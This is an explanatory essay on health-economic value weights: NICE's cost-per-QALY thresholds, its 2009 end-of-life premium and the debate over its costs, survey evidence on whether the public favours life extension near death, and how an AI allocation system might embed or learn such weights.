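# Whose value weights should an AI system use for tradeoffs over life and cost?

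## What is a value weight, and what does it do?

A value weight is a number that multiplies a health gain so that it counts for more or less than an equal gain to someone else. Health systems use these weights because no budget covers every treatment that would help. They have to compare, for example, hip replacements with a drug that gives people with advanced cancer a few more months, and the result depends on how much each gain is worth and whether it matters who receives it.

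In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) must fund, and it publishes its methods and reasons. In 2009 NICE began to give extra weight to treatments that extend life near death, and in 2022 it replaced that rule with a weight for severe illness. An AI system that ranks patients or treatments also has to compare benefits to different patients, so whoever builds one has to choose weights too.

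### Measuring health and what it costs

The usual unit of comparison is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. NICE defines one QALY as a year of life in perfect health. Two years at half of full health also make one QALY. To score quality of life, NICE recommends a questionnaire on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A set of values that reflects the views of the general public then turns the five answers into one score. Full health scores 1, a state as bad as being dead scores 0, and states that the public considers worse than being dead score below 0.

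POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives the example of an invented patient called Helen. Without treatment, she lives three more years at a quality of 0.61, which makes 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she lives five years at 0.97, which makes 4.85. The treatment adds 3.02 QALYs, of which 1.08 come from improving the first three years and 1.94 from the two additional years. The calculation puts both gains on a single scale.

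The cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment over current care, divided by the extra QALYs it brings. The Social Agency's *NICE Listens*, the report of a public dialogue that NICE commissioned in 2025, gives a simple example. A treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year. It therefore adds half a QALY for £10,000, which is £20,000 per QALY.

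Whether £20,000 is a good price depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest cost per QALY that a health system will normally accept. NICE uses a range rather than a single cutoff, and since April 2026 that range has been £25,000 to £35,000. In its manual, NICE tells its committees to consider other factors more closely as the cost rises through the range, and to require an increasingly strong case above it.

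The reason to have a threshold is opportunity cost, meaning the health lost elsewhere when money goes to one treatment. When NICE approves a drug, the money comes out of existing budgets, so some other patients get less care. Claxton, Martin and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained 773 QALYs for every £10 million it spent, or one QALY for every £12,936, as reported in *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*. At that rate, moving £20,000 out of ordinary NHS care loses about one and a half QALYs.

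The estimate is below NICE's range. NICE says the right threshold is the opportunity cost of the care that a new treatment displaces, but that it lacks the information on competing programmes to set a precise figure. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) replies that studies using different methods and data repeatedly produce estimates well below the range. If those estimates are right, a treatment that NICE accepts at £30,000 per QALY takes more than two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides, even before any value weight is applied.

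### The decision rule with a weight in it

Without a weight, a health system accepts a treatment if its cost per QALY is at or below the threshold. With a weight, w, the rule becomes:

extra cost ÷ (w × QALYs gained) ≤ threshold

If a treatment costs £20,000 more than current care and adds 0.4 QALYs, it costs £50,000 per QALY, which is well above NICE's range. If the patients qualify for a weight of 1.7, the highest that NICE gives for severe illness, the 0.4 QALYs count as 0.68. The cost per weighted QALY then falls to about £29,400, which is inside the range, although the treatment's price and the patients' actual gain haven't changed.

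The same calculation can be reversed to find the smallest weight that would justify accepting a treatment, by dividing its cost per QALY by the threshold. A NICE committee did this in 2009 for sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug that cost around £50,000 per QALY. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) reports that the committee noted the gains would have to count for 70 percent more than usual to bring the figure down to the £30,000 threshold (£50,000 ÷ £30,000 is about 1.67). NICE recommended the drug. If cost and QALYs were all that mattered, approving any treatment above the threshold would imply a minimum weight, even if the committee never mentioned one.

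What the weight costs other patients is easier to see in a different layout, which NICE calls net health benefit. One takes the QALYs that a treatment adds and subtracts the QALYs that the same money would have produced elsewhere. NICE wants to see the result at both ends of its range, with and without the weight. For the example treatment, adding a row for Claxton and colleagues' estimate, the figures are:

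| Cost of producing one QALY elsewhere | QALYs lost elsewhere for £20,000 | Net benefit, w = 1 | Net benefit, w = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | 0.57 | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| £25,000 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| £12,936 | 1.55 | −1.15 | −0.87 |

Every figure in the unweighted column is negative, so funding this treatment reduces the population's total health whichever of the three values is correct. NICE still allows a committee to recommend such a treatment, on the ground that there is an ethical reason to value these patients' gains more highly. A weight above 1 therefore allows a committee to accept less health overall in return for more of it going to a particular group. The weight of 1.7 is enough to justify funding the treatment at a threshold of £35,000, but not at £25,000.

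Multiplying both sides of the rule by w leaves the QALYs unweighted and raises the threshold instead. NICE describes its severity weight this way, as in effect a higher threshold for some treatments. Weighting the QALYs and raising the threshold lead to the same decision in the example above, but Round and Paulden (2017), in *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations*, explain why they can lead to different decisions in other cases.

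Value weights should also apply to the people who bear the opportunity cost. Suppose £20,000 buys one QALY elsewhere, and a health system values the QALYs of patients with a certain illness at 2.5 times the normal rate, so it pays up to £50,000 per QALY to treat them. If the money comes entirely from other patients with the same illness, the system can take up to 2.5 QALYs from one group for each QALY it gives to another group with an identical claim, and the threshold should have stayed at £20,000. If none of the losers have the illness, £50,000 is correct. In mixed cases, the correct threshold is between the two. If half of the lost QALYs belong to patients with the illness, for instance, the average weight on the losses is 1.75, and the highest justifiable price is 2.5 ÷ 1.75 × £20,000, or about £28,600. This correction requires knowing whose care a new treatment displaces, which NICE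 does not know.

The policies also differ for a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. For example, a treatment might cost more than current care, add 1 QALY to a group with a weight of 1.7, and take 1.2 QALYs from a group with a weight of 1. It causes a net loss of 0.2 QALYs, so it would fail at any threshold. If the weights are applied to the QALYs, the result is a gain of 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5 weighted QALYs, and the treatment may look worth buying.

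### Why a weight of 1 is also a value judgement

Setting w = 1 leaves the QALY figures unchanged, but it is still an ethical position on who should get treatment, because it counts every QALY the same, whoever receives it. Under this rule, 0.4 QALYs for someone about to lose almost all of their remaining health count as much as 0.4 QALYs for someone who can expect thirty good years either way. A person may think that is correct, but many people reject it.

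Treating QALYs equally is also not the same as treating people equally, as Shah and colleagues point out. Consider a drug that gives Helen one more year of life but leaves her quality of life at 0.61. That year counts as 0.61 QALYs, whereas a year for someone in full health counts as 1. For the two years to count equally, Helen's gain would need a weight of about 1.64. Using w = 1 therefore means counting the saving of a disabled or chronically ill person's life as a smaller benefit, and anyone who believes that a year of life is worth the same to everybody has to reject it in this case.

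In its 2003 methods guide, NICE explained that it weighted QALYs equally because of an "absence of consensus" on whether patients' characteristics should change the value of a QALY. That is a sensible way to run a committee, but disagreement about the right weight is not evidence that it is 1. Under the 2026 manual, committees still start from equal weights, and only departures need support from reason, coherence and the available evidence.

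There is still a good case for starting with equal weights. They produce the most health for the money, and many health economists regard "a QALY is a QALY" as a basic principle of fair allocation. Exceptions are also hard to limit. Round and Paulden cite a review that found 19 characteristics proposed as grounds for a weight, and one patient can have several. For a dying child, a health system should multiply a weight for nearness to death by a weight for youth only if the two are independent, which Round and Paulden think unlikely. No theory predicts whether the correct joint weight is larger or smaller than the product, so researchers would have to measure it.

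### The same formula inside an AI system

An objective function is the formula that an AI system or algorithm tries to make as large as possible. For a system that chooses treatments within a fixed budget, a natural one is:

total value = (w₁ × gain to patient 1) + (w₂ × gain to patient 2) + …

In the simplest case, where the system can fund each treatment separately and in any amount, maximising this total gives the decision rule again. The system funds the treatment with the lowest cost per weighted QALY, then the next lowest, and so on until the money runs out. The cost per weighted QALY of the last treatment it funds is the threshold.

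A system that orders a waiting list or reviews requests for insurance coverage may never calculate a QALY. It might instead use predicted survival or the chance of avoiding a hospital stay. But if it trades benefits to different people against each other or against cost, its rankings imply a rate of exchange, which has the same function as w.

Designers can write the weights down, as NICE does, so anyone with access can read them and object. A system can also learn them from data. Suppose an insurer's human reviewers approved cancer drugs at up to £50,000 per QALY but other drugs only up to £30,000, and the insurer trains a model to imitate those decisions. A model that imitates them well will act as though a QALY for a cancer patient were worth about 1.67 times as much as one for any other patient, even though nobody chose that weight or wrote it into the code. Removing the diagnosis from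 the data may not remove the weight if the model can infer cancer from the name of the drug.

A tester can look for a learned weight using the backwards calculation from the sunitinib case. The tester gives the system requests that differ only in price, notes the price per QALY at which it switches from approval to refusal, and repeats the test for another group of patients. The ratio of the two prices is the relative weight. The tester may find no single ratio, because a learned model may not be consistent from one case to the next.

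### Preferences, standing and authority

Someone who asks where a weight of 1.7 comes from could be asking what people prefer, whose preferences should count, or who has the authority to set the number. People arguing about weights often shift from one question to another.

What people prefer is a question of fact that surveys and organised discussions can help answer. The answer has to include a size as well as a direction, because knowing that the public wants a weight above 1 does not help a committee choose between 1.2 and 3. NICE, for example, believes that people in the UK place a high value on treating the most severe diseases, but has said it needs more research on how much extra weight they would give those diseases.

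No survey can establish whose preferences should count, because researchers must decide whom to survey before they begin. NICE takes its quality-of-life scores from the general population. In the dialogue that The Social Agency ran, several members of the public disagreed and wanted the scores to reflect the views of people who have the condition, especially when it is rare. This disagreement would remain even if both groups reported their preferences with perfect accuracy.

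Law and institutions determine who has the authority to set value weights. NICE's Board has the final say on the values in its decisions, but the government controls the threshold, and NICE could not raise it in 2026 without a direction from the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care. NICE considers this proper because taxes pay for the service. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues complain that the government chose the new range under pressure from the United States and drug companies, with no evidence that the opportunity cost had changed. If they are right, ministers may have made a bad decision that was still theirs to make. Conversely, researchers can measure public preferences well but have no mandate to impose them. A developer who selects the training data for a hospital's ranking system sets its weights, but may have neither the evidence nor the mandate to do so.

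## Why did England pay more for life-extending treatments near death from 2009?

NICE began to pay more for life-extending treatments near death after a public dispute over cancer drugs that the NHS refused to fund. Its committees had already made occasional exceptions. In 2001, one committee recommended riluzole for motor neurone disease at £34,000 to £43,500 per QALY, partly because the patients were severely ill and had little time to live. But committees had no official instruction to depart systematically from equal weights until 2009 (Shah, 2017, *Valuing health at the end of life*).

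### From refused cancer drugs to the Richards report

By 2008 some patients wanted to buy the refused drugs themselves while the NHS provided the rest of their care, but the government did not allow it. Supporters of these "top-ups" thought the ban was inhumane, while opponents feared one standard of care for the rich and another for the poor. Alan Johnson, the health secretary, defended the ban for months, then in June 2008 asked Mike Richards, the government's cancer director, to review it.

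While Richards was working, NICE provisionally rejected four kidney cancer drugs. iDSI's *A Terrible Beauty* (2016), a history of NICE, reports that the drugs extended some patients' lives by up to six months but cost around six times the £30,000 per QALY then at the top of NICE's normal range. Patients picketed NICE, and critics accused it of "barbarism".

In his November 2008 report, Richards proposed letting patients top up their NHS care with private drugs if they received those drugs separately. He also recommended that NICE and the health department consider a more generous threshold for treatments near the end of life, if the NHS could afford one. A higher threshold would also reduce the demand for top-ups, because patients don't have to buy drugs that the NHS already provides. NICE described its own proposals that month as "our contribution to finding a solution to the issue of co-payments".

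### The 2009 criteria

The new rule took effect on 5 January 2009. Under NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009), a treatment that cost more than £30,000 per QALY could receive special consideration if it met three conditions:

- The patients had a short life expectancy, normally less than 24 months.
- There was enough evidence that the treatment extended life, normally by at least three months, compared with current NHS treatment.
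- The treatment was for a small patient population.

NICE's first draft required a "substantial" extension of life and no more than 7,000 new patients a year. After a consultation, NICE made the life-extension condition more specific and the population condition less specific, and in 2016 it dropped the population condition. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's policies from 1999 to 2018, notes that NICE never offered an empirical or theoretical basis for any of these three changes.

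Meeting the conditions did not guarantee approval. Shah reports that of the first 23 treatments committees considered under the rule, 13 met all the conditions and eight won a recommendation. Committees recommended only one of the four kidney cancer drugs, sunitinib from the earlier example, and only after its manufacturer agreed to supply the first cycle of treatment free.

### How £50,000 per QALY became a weight of 1.7

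NICE told committees to assume that patients would spend their extra time at the quality of life of a healthy person of the same age. Committees then had to consider how much additional weight the QALYs would need to bring the treatment within the normal cost-effectiveness range. NICE did not set a value weight itself.

Suppose a drug costs £15,000 more than current care and gives patients six more months at a quality of life of 0.6. It adds 0.3 QALYs, at £50,000 each. If healthy people of that age have a quality of life of 0.8, the committee counts 0.4 QALYs instead, and the cost per QALY falls to £37,500. Giving those QALYs a weight of 1.25 then lowers it to £30,000. Together the two adjustments multiply the original QALYs by about 1.67.

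The quality adjustment is larger for sicker patients. At a quality of 0.4, it would double the QALYs. The adjustment removes the objection that a year of life counts for less when the person is ill, but only for patients near death. Shah found no reason for the adjustment in NICE's advice.

The committee works out the further weight backwards from the price, as before, so the calculation shows how large a weight the price requires but not whether that weight is too large. In practice, a limit emerged from the committee's decisions. One analysis that Shah cites put the effective threshold between 2009 and 2015 at around £49,000 per QALY, and other sources refer to £50,000. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* (McHugh, Baker and colleagues, 2015) quotes an implied weight of 1.7 from a review of NICE's decisions, which is £50,000 divided by £30,000, the top of the usual range.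 Measured against the bottom of the range, £20,000, the weight would be 2.5.

NICE had warned Johnson in writing that the rule would increase NHS spending, and Johnson accepted this. Political pressure continued despite the extra spending, and in 2010 a new government created the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet appraised. Michael Rawlins, who chaired NICE when it introduced the premium, later called the fund "stupid", arguing that the government could have told NICE to use a higher threshold, say £60,000, and obtained discounts.

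According to an analysis that Shah cites, the vast majority of the uses the fund covered would not have met the end-of-life criteria. *NICE and Fair?* notes that only cancer drugs had ever benefited from the premium. Political demand seems to have been more for cancer drugs than for extra life near death.

### What NICE knew about public opinion

NICE justified the rule partly by appealing to the public's values. It wrote in its annual report, "We know that people value any extra time at the end of their life." Rawlins and two colleagues went further in a 2010 article quoted by McHugh and colleagues, writing that the public "places special value on treatments that prolong life" for dying patients, even if the gain is only a few months.

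Almost everyone values extra time, including people with decades left. A premium for life-extending treatments therefore requires people to value a gain near death more than an equal gain to someone else, and by enough to accept the loss to other patients.

NICE had little evidence for that in 2009. Richards had found a general view among stakeholders that drugs for patients in their last months or years should have very high priority. But a report from the University of Sheffield called the review "highly selective" in whom it consulted and how it obtained their views. In November 2008, NICE's Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public that advises it on ethical questions, discussed when NICE might exceed its threshold. Only 10 of 29 members thought it acceptable to do so to extend life.

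NICE's consultation on the draft rule drew more than 800 comments from 300 respondents. Some supported the rule, in part because they thought QALYs missed benefits that matter to dying people. Respondents also told NICE, before it adopted the premium, that evidence was lacking, "particularly on societal preferences with respect to end-of-life". Later surveys produced conflicting results.

### The health lost elsewhere

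Kalipso Chalkidou, who directed NICE's international arm, wrote in *Evidence and values* (2012) that the rule advised committees to "value the lives of (mostly) dying cancer patients more" than the lives of people with other conditions, some of them curable.

Collins and Latimer estimated the size of that effect in the *BMJ* in 2013. For the end-of-life treatments that NICE approved between 2009 and 2011, they multiplied the extra cost per patient by the expected number of patients, which gave a total of about £549 million a year. They then calculated how many QALYs the NHS could have produced with that money at £20,000 or £30,000 each, and subtracted the QALYs that the drugs provided. The net loss was between 5,933 and 15,098 QALYs a year.

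These figures imply that the drugs themselves added roughly 12,400 QALYs a year. From that one can work out the value weight at which the gains would equal the losses, and repeat the calculation with Claxton and colleagues' lower estimate of what the NHS spends to produce a QALY:

| Cost of producing one QALY elsewhere | QALYs lost elsewhere each year | Net loss each year | Weight needed to break even |
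|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 18,300 | 5,933 | 1.5 |
| £20,000 | 27,450 | 15,098 | 2.2 |
| £12,936 | about 42,400 | about 30,100 | 3.4 |

A weight of 1.7 is therefore enough only if a QALY elsewhere costs about £26,000 or more.

Paul Catchpole of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry objected that the estimates rested on "highly simplistic assumptions". In *Analysis of the impact of extending end of life treatments* (2013), he discusses one of these assumptions in detail, that society gives no priority to dying patients, and argues that the surveys behind it were less one-sided than Collins and Latimer suggested. If he is right, the loss may be worth accepting, as Collins and Latimer allowed. But the figures in the table don't depend on public opinion, which matters only for whether people would accept a weight as high as the one in the last column.

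A much larger study by Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), *Population-health impact of new drugs*, covers 183 new drugs of all kinds that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They took the costs and QALYs per patient mainly from NICE's documents and estimated the number of patients from sales data. They assumed that other NHS care produces one QALY for every £15,000 spent, which is the health department's own figure. The drugs produced 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion, which could have produced 5 million QALYs in other NHS care, so the net loss was about 1.25 million QALYs.

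That total depends heavily on the figure of £15,000 per QALY. Economists have disputed the research behind such low figures, for example in the Office of Health Economics' *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* (2013). At £20,000 the overall loss almost disappears, and at £30,000 it becomes a gain.

The result for cancer drugs depends less on the threshold used. They cost £22.7 billion and produced 0.64 million QALYs, or about £35,500 per QALY, so they reduced total health even at the top of NICE's range. At a threshold of £15,000 per QALY, other patients lost about 2.4 QALYs for each one that cancer patients gained. Not every cancer drug qualified for the premium, so these figures don't isolate its effect. The study also leaves out the rebates that drug companies pay to the government, although Naci and colleagues think these were too small to matter much.

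### Can the premium be justified?

A loss of total health can be worth accepting if there is a good ethical reason for it. According to Shah's summary of a 2013 paper, the health economist Richard Cookson considered eleven ethical arguments for NICE's rule and rejected them all. He thought some had no place in a national agency's systematic assessment of value for money, even if a politician or doctor might properly act on them in an emergency. He found others relevant, but concluded that applying them consistently would give "something quite different" from the rule.

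Cookson thought the duty to rescue was out of place here. Most people feel they must save someone in immediate danger, even when the money could save more lives elsewhere. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, gives the example of the miners trapped underground in Chile in 2010. If a minister had refused to rescue them because the cost per life year was 20 percent above the health service's threshold, the public would have been outraged.

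The usual explanation is that rescuers know who the victims are. But NICE writes rules for patients it will never meet, and the people who lose care to pay for a new drug may be dying too. Sinclair also doubts that being identifiable should matter. If a panel funded a drug for a patient it had met but refused it to a clinically identical patient it hadn't met, the second patient could reasonably call this unfair.

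Sinclair instead defends rescue by arguing that people need time to prepare for death. They may want to settle their affairs, say goodbye and come to terms with their lives. Cookson had considered the need for time to settle one's affairs, and thought it would lead to a different rule. Sinclair also finds that NICE's criteria fit this need badly. Sinclair would count the time from diagnosis, because a patient who has known for years has had time to prepare. Two years is probably more than most people need, while the three-month minimum excludes a drug that gives a second week to someone who has only one. Sinclair admits that the principle of giving people time to prepare awkwardly favours preventing heart attacks, which kill without warning, over preventing slow-growing cancers.

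Another argument is that people with little time left are the worst off, so fairness requires helping them first. Cookson replied that nearness to death is too narrow a measure of how badly off someone is, and that severity is a matter of degree, whereas NICE's rule had a cutoff. Paulden and colleagues made a similar point in 2014. The rule could cover a patient with just under two years to live in good health but not one with just over two years in poor health. It also took no account of age, so a 35-year-old and an 85-year-old with a year left had the same claim to the premium, although the younger patient stood to lose decades more.

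Defenders of the rule can answer that every rule needs a cutoff, and that NICE said life expectancy should "normally" be less than 24 months, which left some room for exceptions. This addresses the objection about patients just either side of the cutoff, but it doesn't explain why eligibility should depend on remaining time and not on quality of life. In 2022, NICE replaced the rule with a severity modifier, which takes both into account.

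The scarcity argument is that each month of life becomes more valuable as fewer remain. The fact that dying people will often pay almost anything for more time is weak evidence for giving that time extra weight in public spending, because they have few other uses for their money, while the NHS has many. The idea that scarce time is worth more in itself is harder to dismiss, though Cookson thought it was the wrong kind of consideration for NICE. It would also support a different policy, one that gave the most weight to the first extra month and less to later months. And if someone's last months are so valuable, relieving pain during them should be valuable too, but a treatment that only improved quality of life could not qualify.

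NICE also wanted to encourage innovation, especially for small groups with incurable illnesses. A company that develops a drug for few patients may need to charge a higher price to recover its costs. This is a reason to pay more for drugs for rare diseases, whether or not the patients are close to death. The argument also depends on whether the extra money goes to research or profit. Rawlins complained in 2008 that the kidney cancer drugs could be made for about a tenth of their price, and that companies charged what they thought the market would bear. His comparison overstates the profit because manufacturing costs don't include research. Still, a company has little reason to ask for £30,000 per QALY if it knows NICE will accept £50,000.

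NICE draws on several ethical traditions, and a committee might think that the arguments from rescue, fairness and scarcity together justify a premium that none of them would justify alone. All three favour patients with little time left. But they differ on whether age matters, when to start measuring the time left and how much extra life should count, and those details decide who gets the drug.

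The remaining defence, from Rawlins and colleagues, is that the public wants these gains to count for more. Cookson's objections would matter less if it did, since a public agency can have good reason to respect a widely shared preference that no single theory explains. But if the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, people would have to value the gains from the drugs approved between 2009 and 2011 at more than twice the normal rate to justify approving them.

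## Does the public give extra weight to life extension near death?

Survey results are mixed on whether the public wants to give extra weight to life extension near death, but more surveys have failed to find support for this than have found it. Surveys more consistently show that many people would choose a better quality of life near death over a little more time.

### How researchers ask the question

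Nobody can watch the public divide up a health budget, so researchers run stated preference studies, surveys that infer values from choices between hypothetical options. Many simply ask which of two patients the health service should treat. Others use more elaborate methods:

- In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two patients while the researchers systematically vary features such as life expectancy and the size of the gain. The pattern of choices shows how much each feature matters.
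- In a person trade-off, people state how many patients of one kind the health service would have to treat to equal treating a given number of another kind. Someone who thinks that helping 10 dying patients is as good as giving 15 other patients the same gain is applying a weight of 1.5.
- In a budget allocation, people divide a fixed sum between two groups of patients.
- In a willingness-to-pay survey, people state the most money they would give up for a benefit, usually one to their own health.

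Any of these methods can test for a premium if the gains are equal and the patients differ in how long they have left to live. But willingness-to-pay studies usually measure what people want for themselves, while the other methods usually measure what people think the health service should do.

### Counting the studies

In 2018 Shah, Aki Tsuchiya and Allan Wailoo reviewed 23 studies relevant to the question, published between 2000 and 2017. They judged eight to be consistent with a premium, 11 not consistent, and four mixed or inconclusive. Ten surveyed only people in the UK, whose views NICE had cited in support of its rule. Of those ten, two were consistent with a premium, five were not, and three were mixed.

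The reviewers had to use judgement to sort the studies because there is no agreed threshold for what counts as support. They followed the original researchers' conclusions where they could. But only nine of the 23 studies mentioned the end of life in their aims, so the reviewers often had to extract an answer from data collected for another purpose. When unsure, they asked the study's author to check their verdict.

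Some studies in the review could have been classified differently. Dolan and Cookson (2000) asked 60 people whether to give ten more years to patients who had ten years left or to patients who had 30. Half chose the patients with ten years, 2 percent chose those with 30, and 48 percent gave both the same priority. In the review, this counts as mixed evidence. A South Korean discrete choice experiment with 800 people counts as support for extra weight near death, because respondents would give up 0.39 QALYs to treat someone whose life expectancy was shorter, usually by five years. But the patients in that survey had from one to 35 years left, so the result is only partly about people near death.

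The count also treats every study equally, whether it interviewed 50 people or surveyed 17,657. Two large UK experiments with very similar designs, Rowen and colleagues (2016) and Shah and colleagues (2015), fall on opposite sides. Three of the studies rely on what people would pay for their own health, with two for a premium and one against. Excluding those three leaves six for and ten against. Neither tally gives a committee a weight to use, since a study that implies a weight of 1.1 counts the same as one that implies 3.

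### Studies that found a premium

The most detailed evidence in favour comes from southern Spain, where Pinto Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2014), in *Valuing QALYS at the end of life*, interviewed 813 people face to face in three separate surveys. They described three patients:

- One has a temporary illness. For six months the patient will be at 30 percent of full health, and will then recover completely. Treatment raises those six months to 80 percent.
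- One is dying, with three months left at 50 percent of full health. Treatment adds six months at the same quality.
- One is dying, with six months left at 30 percent of full health. Palliative care, which relieves symptoms without prolonging life, raises those months to 80 percent.

Each treatment adds 0.25 QALYs, so someone who applied equal weights would have no reason to prefer any of them. The person trade-off gave these results:

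| Choice | Share who preferred the first option | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life for a dying patient, or relief from a temporary illness | 55% | 1.14 |
| Palliative care for a dying patient, or relief from a temporary illness | 83% | 3.35 |
| Palliative care or longer life, both for dying patients | 64% | 1.26 |

To calculate the weights, the researchers gave a score of 1 to the kind of patient a respondent preferred. If the respondent thought ten patients of the other kind would balance one of the preferred kind, the other kind scored 0.1. The researchers then averaged the scores for each kind of patient and divided one average by the other.

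The weight for life extension is small. The average rose to 1.36 when the treatments lasted 18 months instead of six, and the median was 1.5 in both cases. All three figures are below the 1.7 that NICE's decisions implied. Pinto Prades and colleagues think the true weight may be higher, because people found the questions hard and mistakes tend to move the result towards 1.

Respondents also disagreed sharply, which the average does not show. About 14 percent thought that extending one dying patient's life was worth at least as much as relieving 1,000 temporary illnesses, and about 12 percent thought the reverse. The willingness-to-pay answers were similarly divided. For a one-in-ten chance that the treatment would work, people offered an average of €647 for the six extra months of life and €371 for relief from the temporary illness, yet 23 percent would pay nothing for the extra months, compared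 with 11 percent for the relief. *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* suggests that moral disagreement may explain why surveys of this kind give mixed results, and the Spanish answers fit that explanation.

A more serious problem is that the patient with the temporary illness will be completely well in six months with or without treatment. Gyrd-Hansen (2017), in *Is there additional value attached to health gains at the end-of-life?*, points out that a preference for dying patients over people who are about to recover does not show that dying patients should come before everybody else. Funding a new cancer drug might take money from people with arthritis or depression, who may be ill for decades. Pinto Prades and colleagues accept that they didn't test this case. Treating a chronic illness usually produces many more QALYs than a few months of extra life,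 so it is difficult to keep the gains equal.

Pennington and colleagues (2015) ran the largest survey in the review, questioning 17,657 people online in nine European countries. They asked how much respondents would pay to gain one QALY for themselves in various ways. After adjusting for price differences between countries, the average was about $11,000 when the gain came from better quality of life, $19,000 when it came from avoiding time in a coma, and $29,000 when it came from extending life when premature death was imminent.

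The coma question gives the better comparison because it also concerns additional life in the near future. The threat of death raised the value of a QALY by about half compared with that question. People valued a QALY from life extension near death about 2.6 times as much as one from better quality of life, but much of that difference comes from their valuing longer life over better life, whether or not they are about to die.

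Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too high for public decisions, because dying people have few other uses for their money. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Pennington and colleagues acknowledge it, but it can't explain everything. Shiroiwa and colleagues (2010) surveyed 5,620 people in six countries about their willingness to pay, and in five of those countries people offered more to save a relative or a stranger than to save themselves. That suggests altruism, but the researchers asked only about strangers in immediate danger of death, so nobody knows whether respondents would have paid as much for strangers who weren't.

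Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo tested the premium more directly in 2014, in interviews with 50 members of the UK public. Respondents could give six more months to a patient with one year left or to a patient with ten years left, or say they had no preference. Most chose the patient with one year left, though a substantial minority chose the other. Gyrd-Hansen calls this weak evidence, and with 50 people the margin of error on a percentage can reach 14 points either way. The choices also don't show how much extra weight respondents would give the patient with one year left, since someone who slightly favours that patient gives the same answer as someone who overwhelmingly does.

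In the same interviews, when two patients had equally long to live, respondents gave priority to the one who had only just learned the prognosis. This result bears on Sinclair's argument about time to prepare for death. NICE's rule did not depend on when patients learned their prognosis.

### Studies that found none

Linley and Hughes (2013) asked 4,118 adults in Great Britain to divide a fixed budget between patients who would die in 18 months without treatment and patients who would die in 60 months. When the groups did not differ in any other way, 34 percent gave more to the patients with 18 months to live, and the most popular choice was an equal split. In *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, Chim, Salkeld and colleagues (2017) adapted the survey for 3,080 Australian adults. About three-quarters did not give more to the patients with 18 months to live, and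 an equal split was again the most popular choice.

These respondents did support giving some patients priority. A majority of the Australians gave more money to patients who had severe disease, had no alternative treatment or were not well off. In the British survey, respondents supported priority for severe illness but not for cancer as such.

An equal split is hard to turn into a value weight. The two groups had the same costs and gains, so anyone applying a weight above 1, even 1.01, should have given the whole budget to the patients with 18 months to live. Respondents who split it equally were therefore not applying a premium in NICE's sense. But someone applying a weight of 1 would have had no reason to prefer an equal split to any other. Many respondents probably wanted both groups to get something.

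Other evidence suggests that people are willing to give up a lot of health to share it among patients. Richardson and colleagues (2012) told 544 Australians about four patients of the same age who would all die immediately without treatment. Respondents received a series of budgets, each of which could buy 12 more years for the first patient, eight for the second, six for the third or four for the fourth. Sixty-nine percent spent one of their first four budgets on the patient who would gain only four years, and the average respondent gave up 37 percent of the life years available. Someone with these values might see no case for an end-of-life premium but still object if the health service refused to treat dying patients at all.

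That could also explain what happened when Chim and colleagues changed the costs and gains. When one group stood to gain less, respondents generally moved money to the group that would gain more, but not for end-of-life treatments. When one group became more expensive to treat, respondents moved money towards it on every criterion except severity. Someone trying to produce the most health would move money away from that group. Someone who wants everyone to have the same chance of treatment has to spend more on expensive patients, and so accepts a higher cost per QALY for them, whether or not they are dying.

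Pinto Prades and colleagues also object that most people would think five years is a very short time to have left, so both groups in the British survey may have seemed to be near death. Abel Olsen (2013) used a wider range of remaining lifetimes. In an online survey, 503 Norwegians chose between patients who had one, three or ten years left without treatment and would gain between one month and three years from it. The time remaining made no difference to their choices. Respondents cared about how long a patient would have lived in total, as in the "fair innings" argument that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life and that those who would die young should come first.

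Age complicates many of these results. Dolan and Shaw (2004) asked 23 people which of six patients should receive a kidney. Most chose the patient who would gain the most years, while a few chose the one who would die soonest. Those few all changed their minds when they learned that this patient was also the oldest. In a survey of 100 people by Dolan and Tsuchiya (2005), younger groups always ranked above older ones, and at every age patients with one year left ranked below those with six. Some of the sympathy for people near death found in surveys may be sympathy for people who die young, and NICE's premium did not distinguish between the two.

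### Do newer studies change the balance?

Gyrd-Hansen's own survey was published too late to be included in the review. In it, 1,000 Danes chose one of four treatments for diseases that would otherwise kill within a few months of diagnosis. Two prevented the disease and two extended life after diagnosis. Every treatment had the same expected gain, one year in good health per person treated. Half the respondents chose for their own insurance policy and half for the health service of another country.

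| Treatment | Gain | Chose it for their own insurance | Chose it for a health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, age 50–60 | 20 years for 5 people in 100 | 39% | 43% |
| Prevention, age 70–80 | 5 years for 20 people in 100 | 23% | 15% |
| Life extension, age 50–60 | 1 year for everyone | 25% | 34% |
| Life extension, age 70–80 | 1 year for everyone | 13% | 9% |

Within each age group, more people chose prevention than life extension, both for themselves and for others. Age had a larger effect than nearness to death when people chose for a health service. More than twice as many people chose to extend the lives of dying people in their fifties as chose to prevent the disease in people in their seventies.

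A weakness of the survey is that the preventive treatments also save people from an early death, so respondents were comparing two ways of dealing with fatal disease. They may have thought 20 extra years for a few people was better than one extra year for everybody. Their answers count against the idea that people prefer late rescue to prevention, but we can't tell from them how respondents would compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement.

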